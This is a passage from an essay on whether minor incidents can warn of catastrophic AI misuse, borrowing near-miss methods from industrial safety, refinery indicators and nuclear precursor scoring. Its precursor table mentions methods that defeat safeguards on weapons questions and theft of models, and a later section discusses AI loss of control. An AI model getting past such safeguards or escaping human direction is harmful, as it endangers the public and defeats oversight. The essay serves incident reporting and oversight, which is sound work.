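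Simple arithmetic supports Guerra's concern. In an invented example, each attempted biological attack has a 5% chance of success, and the authorities notice one failed attempt in ten. They then have about a 66% chance of noticing at least one failure before the first success. If AI raised the chance of success to 20%, the chance of such a warning would fall to about 29%. More capable attackers fail fewer times before they succeed, so warnings become scarcer as the danger grows.

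Aum's failures suggest that the authorities may notice even fewer than one in ten. If the pathogen is contagious, the first successful attack could be catastrophic.

This doesn't make every alarming test result a good reason for restrictions. Somebody could use the same argument to block almost any biological research, including work on vaccines, and even a long history without attacks wouldn't count against it. The argument is most persuasive for measures that are cheap or useful anyway, such as better detection of outbreaks, which would also help against natural diseases. Restrictions that stop legitimate scientists need stronger evidence, which a larger laboratory trial with current models could provide. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million of government funding to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, would be well placed to run such a trial.

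## Which minor events are worth counting as warnings?

A minor event is worth counting as a warning if it was a step toward a particular disaster and little was left to prevent the remaining steps. This test excludes nearly all spam and most fraud, but includes some events that hurt nobody, such as a failed attempt to steal an unreleased AI model. Safety managers and nuclear regulators have long ranked events by what they could have become rather than by the damage they did. Their methods are useful, but the resulting numbers depend more on guesswork than they appear to.

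### Two broken feet

*Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, a study of incidents at seven multinational companies, argues that firms should sort injuries and near misses by the harm they could realistically have caused. In its example, one worker breaks a foot by stepping on a rock in a parking lot, and another breaks a foot when a forklift runs over it. The two injuries look identical in the official US injury log, but the second could much more easily have been a death.

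The companies wanted to know why minor injuries were falling faster than deaths. In the United States, the recordable injury rate had fallen by 51% in 15 years and the death rate by only 25.5%. The researchers collected 1,028 incident reports and judged whether each event could reasonably kill or permanently harm someone if it happened again. They concluded that 21% could. Among injuries that had not been serious, the share ranged from 10% at one company to 36% at another.

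The 21% figure has become popular, and the American insurer SAIF repeats it. *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities* (Krause, 2010) puts the share of lesser injuries with low potential at about 80%. These numbers probably all come from the same research, so they are not independent confirmation.

The study also found that potentially serious events had different causes. Failures in life-saving rules were the main cause of 42% of them and of none of the others. But this contrast is partly circular, because a researcher who reads that someone broke a life-saving rule is likely to judge that the person could have died. A statistical model sorted 78% of 457 cases correctly, but guessing "potentially serious" every time would have been right for 70% of them.

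The researchers deliberately left out fires, explosions and other disasters that killed several people. Their method may help a company find a dangerous forklift before it kills someone, but they did not test whether it can find the precursors of a catastrophe.

### What could have gone differently?

Sorting events by how serious they could have been requires a rule for deciding what might have happened instead. The Campbell Institute's *Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention* (2022) defines a near miss with serious potential as one that could have caused a death or serious injury "if not for certain barriers or countermeasures". Wolters Kluwer, which publishes advice for safety managers, describes a simpler test from an earlier Campbell Institute paper: would the event have been serious if one factor had been different, such as the weather or where somebody was standing?

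This test needs to be stricter for deliberate misuse, because almost any AI misuse could have been catastrophic if the offender had wanted a catastrophe. The factor that changes should be one that could realistically have been different at the time. For example, a classifier might have missed the request, or a scam victim might have had access to a power station's control system.

Managers can also measure safeguards before anything goes wrong. In *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026), trained assessors visited building and utility work sites and recorded each hazard with enough energy to kill, such as a suspended load. They then checked whether each hazard had a control that would work even if someone made a mistake. Companies that controlled a larger share of these hazards had lower rates of serious injury and death.

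The result is encouraging but tentative. Bayona and colleagues recruited 31 companies, then excluded five because their assessors disagreed too much and three as statistical outliers. That would leave 23, fewer than the 26 they calculated they needed. They had injury records for only four months after the site visits, which is a short time to observe rare events.

### The oil industry's four tiers

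The American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754, first published in 2010, applies similar reasoning to fires, explosions and toxic releases. The industry adopted it as its standard set of indicators after Texas City, and it sorts events and conditions into four tiers. The last column below is a rough translation to AI misuse and is not part of the standard.

| Tier | At a refinery | Possible equivalent for AI misuse |
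|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release with serious consequences, or of a large amount of dangerous material | An attack that does major damage |
| 2 | A smaller release, or one with lesser consequences | A limited attack of the same kind |
| 3 | Equipment exceeds its safe limits, or a safety system has to act | A safeguard has to stop a dangerous attempt |
| 4 | Overdue inspections, repairs or training | Unread alerts, or overdue tests of safeguards |

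A large enough release counts as Tier 1 even if nobody is hurt, so a plant's record doesn't look better just because nobody happened to be nearby. Companies report Tiers 1 and 2 in a standard form that allows comparison across the industry. Tiers 3 and 4 are mainly for a plant's own use, because plants' equipment and procedures differ too much for useful comparison.

The Institute draws these tiers as a pyramid, but unlike in Heinrich's, every level concerns the same hazard. The overfilled towers that BP never counted would have belonged in Tier 3, but a cut finger does not belong in any tier. The tiers still don't establish how many Tier 3 events to expect for each Tier 1 disaster, or that reducing one will reduce the other.

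### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further and calculates how close each event came to damaging the reactor's core, which can release large amounts of radioactive material. It does this through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which it set up after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the screening process. Reactor operators must report certain failures and shutdowns. The Idaho National Laboratory compares each report with a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power or a failure of emergency cooling, and screens out about 85% of the reports. An NRC analyst then looks for simple reasons to dismiss the rest, for instance that a pump was out of service only briefly. The analyst also checks what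 else was broken at the time, because two faults that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

For the events that remain, the analyst adjusts a computer model of that plant to match what happened and calculates the chance of core damage. In the model, equipment that failed stays failed, while equipment that worked keeps its usual chance of failing, so that good luck doesn't lower the estimate. A second analyst checks the result, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment on any event that qualifies as a precursor.

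Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor loses outside power while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. The other generator has a 1 in 20 chance of failing. If it fails, there is a 1 in 50 chance that the crew won't restore power in time.

chance of core damage = 1/20 × 1/50 = 1/1,000

The event gets this score even if the generator starts immediately and nothing else goes wrong. If both generators had been available, the chance would have been one in 20,000, assuming they fail independently.

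The NRC can also score a fault that had no consequences. Suppose the same generator was broken for 90 days at a plant that loses outside power once in 50 years on average. The chance of an outage in those 90 days is about 0.005. The broken generator raises the chance of core damage during an outage by 0.00095 (from one in 20,000 to one in 1,000), so the fault added about five in a million to the risk of core damage.

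The usual threshold for a precursor is a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, and the NRC calls an event "significant" at one in 1,000. The most recent significant precursor was in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the reactor vessel's lid had degraded and other safety equipment might not have worked. The NRC put the chance of core damage at six in 1,000.

### Has it predicted anything?

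Nobody can say whether the NRC's probabilities are accurate, because no US commercial reactor has suffered core damage since Three Mile Island. The probabilities for the seven most recent significant precursors, from June 1985 to 2002, add up to 0.031. If they are right, there was about a 97% chance that none of the seven would end in core damage. If every probability should have been ten times higher, the chance would still have been 73%, so the absence of core damage is poor evidence that the probabilities are right.

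The best evidence that nuclear precursors can give warning predates the programme. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and operators made a similar mistake, but they took more than two hours to close the backup valve. By then the core was badly damaged. An analyst who had studied the first event could have named the weak valve and the likely error, though not the plant or the date.

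Relief valves stuck open again at Davis-Besse in 1985 and at Turkey Point in Florida in 1986. Both events appear on the NRC's list of significant precursors, and both times the backup valve was closed in time to prevent core damage. These outcomes are at least consistent with the industry having learned from Three Mile Island.

The programme also shows why counting precursors is not enough, since a few events can account for most of the risk. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the year's 165 event reports led to 24 closer analyses, and the NRC counted ten precursors for the year, including one that had no event report. There were 74 precursors in the decade to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total calculated risk, so each was on average about 67 times as dangerous as one of the other 72.

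The NRC found no overall trend in the number of precursors during the decade and takes this as a sign that its oversight is working. That reading is generous, because when two events dominate ten years of data, only a very large change in risk would show up as a trend.

The method can also miss hazards that its models leave out. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to its plant models only in December 2017, and most of the models still don't include fires or floods that start inside the plant. More importantly for misuse, the programme does not analyse security-related reports, so its record covers equipment failures, mistakes and bad weather but not people trying to cause a meltdown.

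### Scoring AI misuse

By the same arithmetic, one AI near miss can matter more than thousands of minor cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that criminals use AI to send 100,000 scam messages, each with a one in a billion chance of leading to a catastrophe. Their combined score is 0.0001. Suppose also that a capable attacker gets past every safeguard but the last, with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. That event scores 0.001, ten times as much as all the scams together.

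This result depends entirely on the invented probabilities. The next table changes only the guess about the scams.

| Chance that one scam leads to catastrophe | Score for 100,000 scams | Compared with the one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001 | One-tenth as much |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001 | The same |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | Ten times as much |

Few people have any feeling for the difference between one in a billion and one in ten million, yet here it reverses the conclusion.

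The attacker's score is no more certain. An analyst might guess that the last safeguard had a one in ten chance of failing, that the attacker would then have had a one in ten chance of completing the attack, and that the damage would then have had a one in ten chance of being catastrophic. Multiplying these gives one in 1,000. If each guess is too low by a factor of three, the true figure is about one in 37, but if each is too high by the same factor, it is one in 27,000, and the attacker matters less than the scams.

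Evidence could narrow the guess about scams more easily than the guess about the attacker. If three billion similar scams had led to no catastrophe, an analyst could rule out, with 95% confidence, a chance above one in a billion per scam, provided that scams and the systems they target stayed much the same. Checking the attacker's score the same way would take about 3,000 attackers who had got equally far. Nuclear analysts have decades of records on how often generators fail to start, but nobody has comparable records on how often the last safeguard stops a determined attacker.

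Attackers also differ from generators because they can try repeatedly. If a safeguard fails one time in ten, someone who can make ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of getting past it. In the example, that alone would raise the attacker's score from 0.001 to 0.0065.

An AI company could avoid some of this false precision by recording which safeguards failed and which remained, without multiplying anything. It could then investigate the cases with the fewest safeguards left. Numerical scores are not good enough to forecast how many catastrophes to expect, but they can help two analysts who rank the same events differently find the guess they disagree on.

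### Candidate precursors, and who could see them

Each event in the table below would complete part of a path to catastrophic misuse, but each can also have a less alarming explanation.

| Event | Why it might matter | Who could observe it | Less alarming explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banned user who sought dangerous biological help returns under a new identity | The person is persistent, and the ban has failed | The AI company; sometimes a reseller | A scientist in a blocked country |
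| A new method reliably defeats safeguards on weapons questions | Anyone who learns it can get past the same control | AI companies; outside testers | A researcher found it and reported it |
| Someone tries to steal an advanced model | Success would remove the developer's controls | The AI company; security agencies | A thief who wants to sell it to a competitor |
| Someone uses a false identity to order controlled biological materials | The buyer may be moving from questions to practical work | Suppliers; regulators; police | A fraudulent purchase for resale |
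| An intruder reaches the control systems of an essential service | The remaining step may be to cause damage | The operator; incident-response firms | A criminal looking for data to sell |

No single organisation can see all of these events. A supplier may see a strange order without knowing that the buyer spent the previous month questioning a chatbot, and the AI company may see the questions but never learn about the order. Each event might look minor to the organisation that saw it, but together they would be much more worrying, like the broken generator and the power cut at the same reactor.

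Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that AI developers can see most hazards before anyone else but have the least incentive to report them. By their reading, the main laws don't fix this. The EU AI Act mostly requires incidents to be reported only after harm has occurred. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, covers the theft of a model only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. As of April 2026, no binding AI rules required developers to report near misses.

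Gomez and colleagues propose that some events should trigger a report without proof of harm, including AI assistance with biological weapons and the theft of a model. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even one case of smallpox. This is sensible for rare precursors, because the purpose of counting smallpox cases is to respond before there are enough of them to show a trend.

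Such rules can also exclude possible warnings. When Gomez and colleagues applied their eight criteria to ten real incidents, they excluded an alleged plot in India to use ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That may be right for a register of AI incidents, but a government watching for biological attacks would want to know about the plot either way. They also left the offender's intent out of their criteria, partly because investigators can rarely establish it at first. Intent matters more for deciding whether an event could lead to something worse.

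A reporting rule can fail if people fear the consequences of reporting. The Campbell Institute found that the chemical company Dow sets annual targets for reducing near misses with serious potential, while some organisations avoid such targets because they might discourage reporting. Avoiding them is probably wiser, because an AI company that rewarded managers for having fewer precursors would give them the same incentive to hide problems that BP's investigators suspected at Texas City.

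### Warnings about loss of control

Researchers have a similar problem with loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Unlike misuse, it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) leave open which incidents should count as early warnings. They found no agreed definition of loss of control and warn that without one, people could overlook real warning signs or "cry wolf" over incidents that don't amount to loss of control.

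One proposal sorts loss-of-control events into three levels by severity and by how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and could mean human extinction. These levels would help people agree on how bad an incident was, but they don't show whether a deviation foreshadows anything worse. One easily contained incident may be a harmless error, while another may expose a weakness in a control that also protects against disaster.

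### When small harms add up

Many small harms can add up to a large one without foreshadowing a different one. If a million people each lose $1,000 to AI-assisted fraud, the losses total $1 billion. Treating that fraud as a warning of a separate event, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, requires evidence that the two are connected.

One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the small events had never happened. Without the million frauds, there would be no $1 billion loss, because the frauds made up all of it, but the risk to the power grid might be the same.

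Gomez and colleagues show how reporting rules can miss accumulated harm. Their example is Grok, an AI system whose users created non-consensual sexualised images at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Someone assessing each image separately might rate it as moderately harmful and never raise an alarm. They propose grouping incidents that share a root cause and assessing the severity of the whole group, much as EU rules require banks to combine related computer failures.

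Grouping incidents by cause could also reveal a precursor to catastrophic misuse. For instance, thousands of people might make abusive images with a trick that also defeats the safeguards on weapons questions. One such case would be enough to justify an urgent repair, and the rest would add to the harm but provide little further warning.

For harms that never stop, Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal rate and responding to abnormal changes, as financial companies do with fraud losses. This could help an AI company notice a new criminal technique.

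Minor misuse deserves action because it hurts people, whether or not it predicts catastrophic misuse. Krause likewise insists that his findings on industrial injuries are no reason to put less emphasis on minor ones. Someone who loses their savings to a voice-cloning scam needs a bank that can freeze the payment, and someone whose face appears in a sexual deepfake needs it taken down. A company that justified this work mainly as protection against catastrophe might cut it if the link proved weak, even though its users were losing as much money as before.
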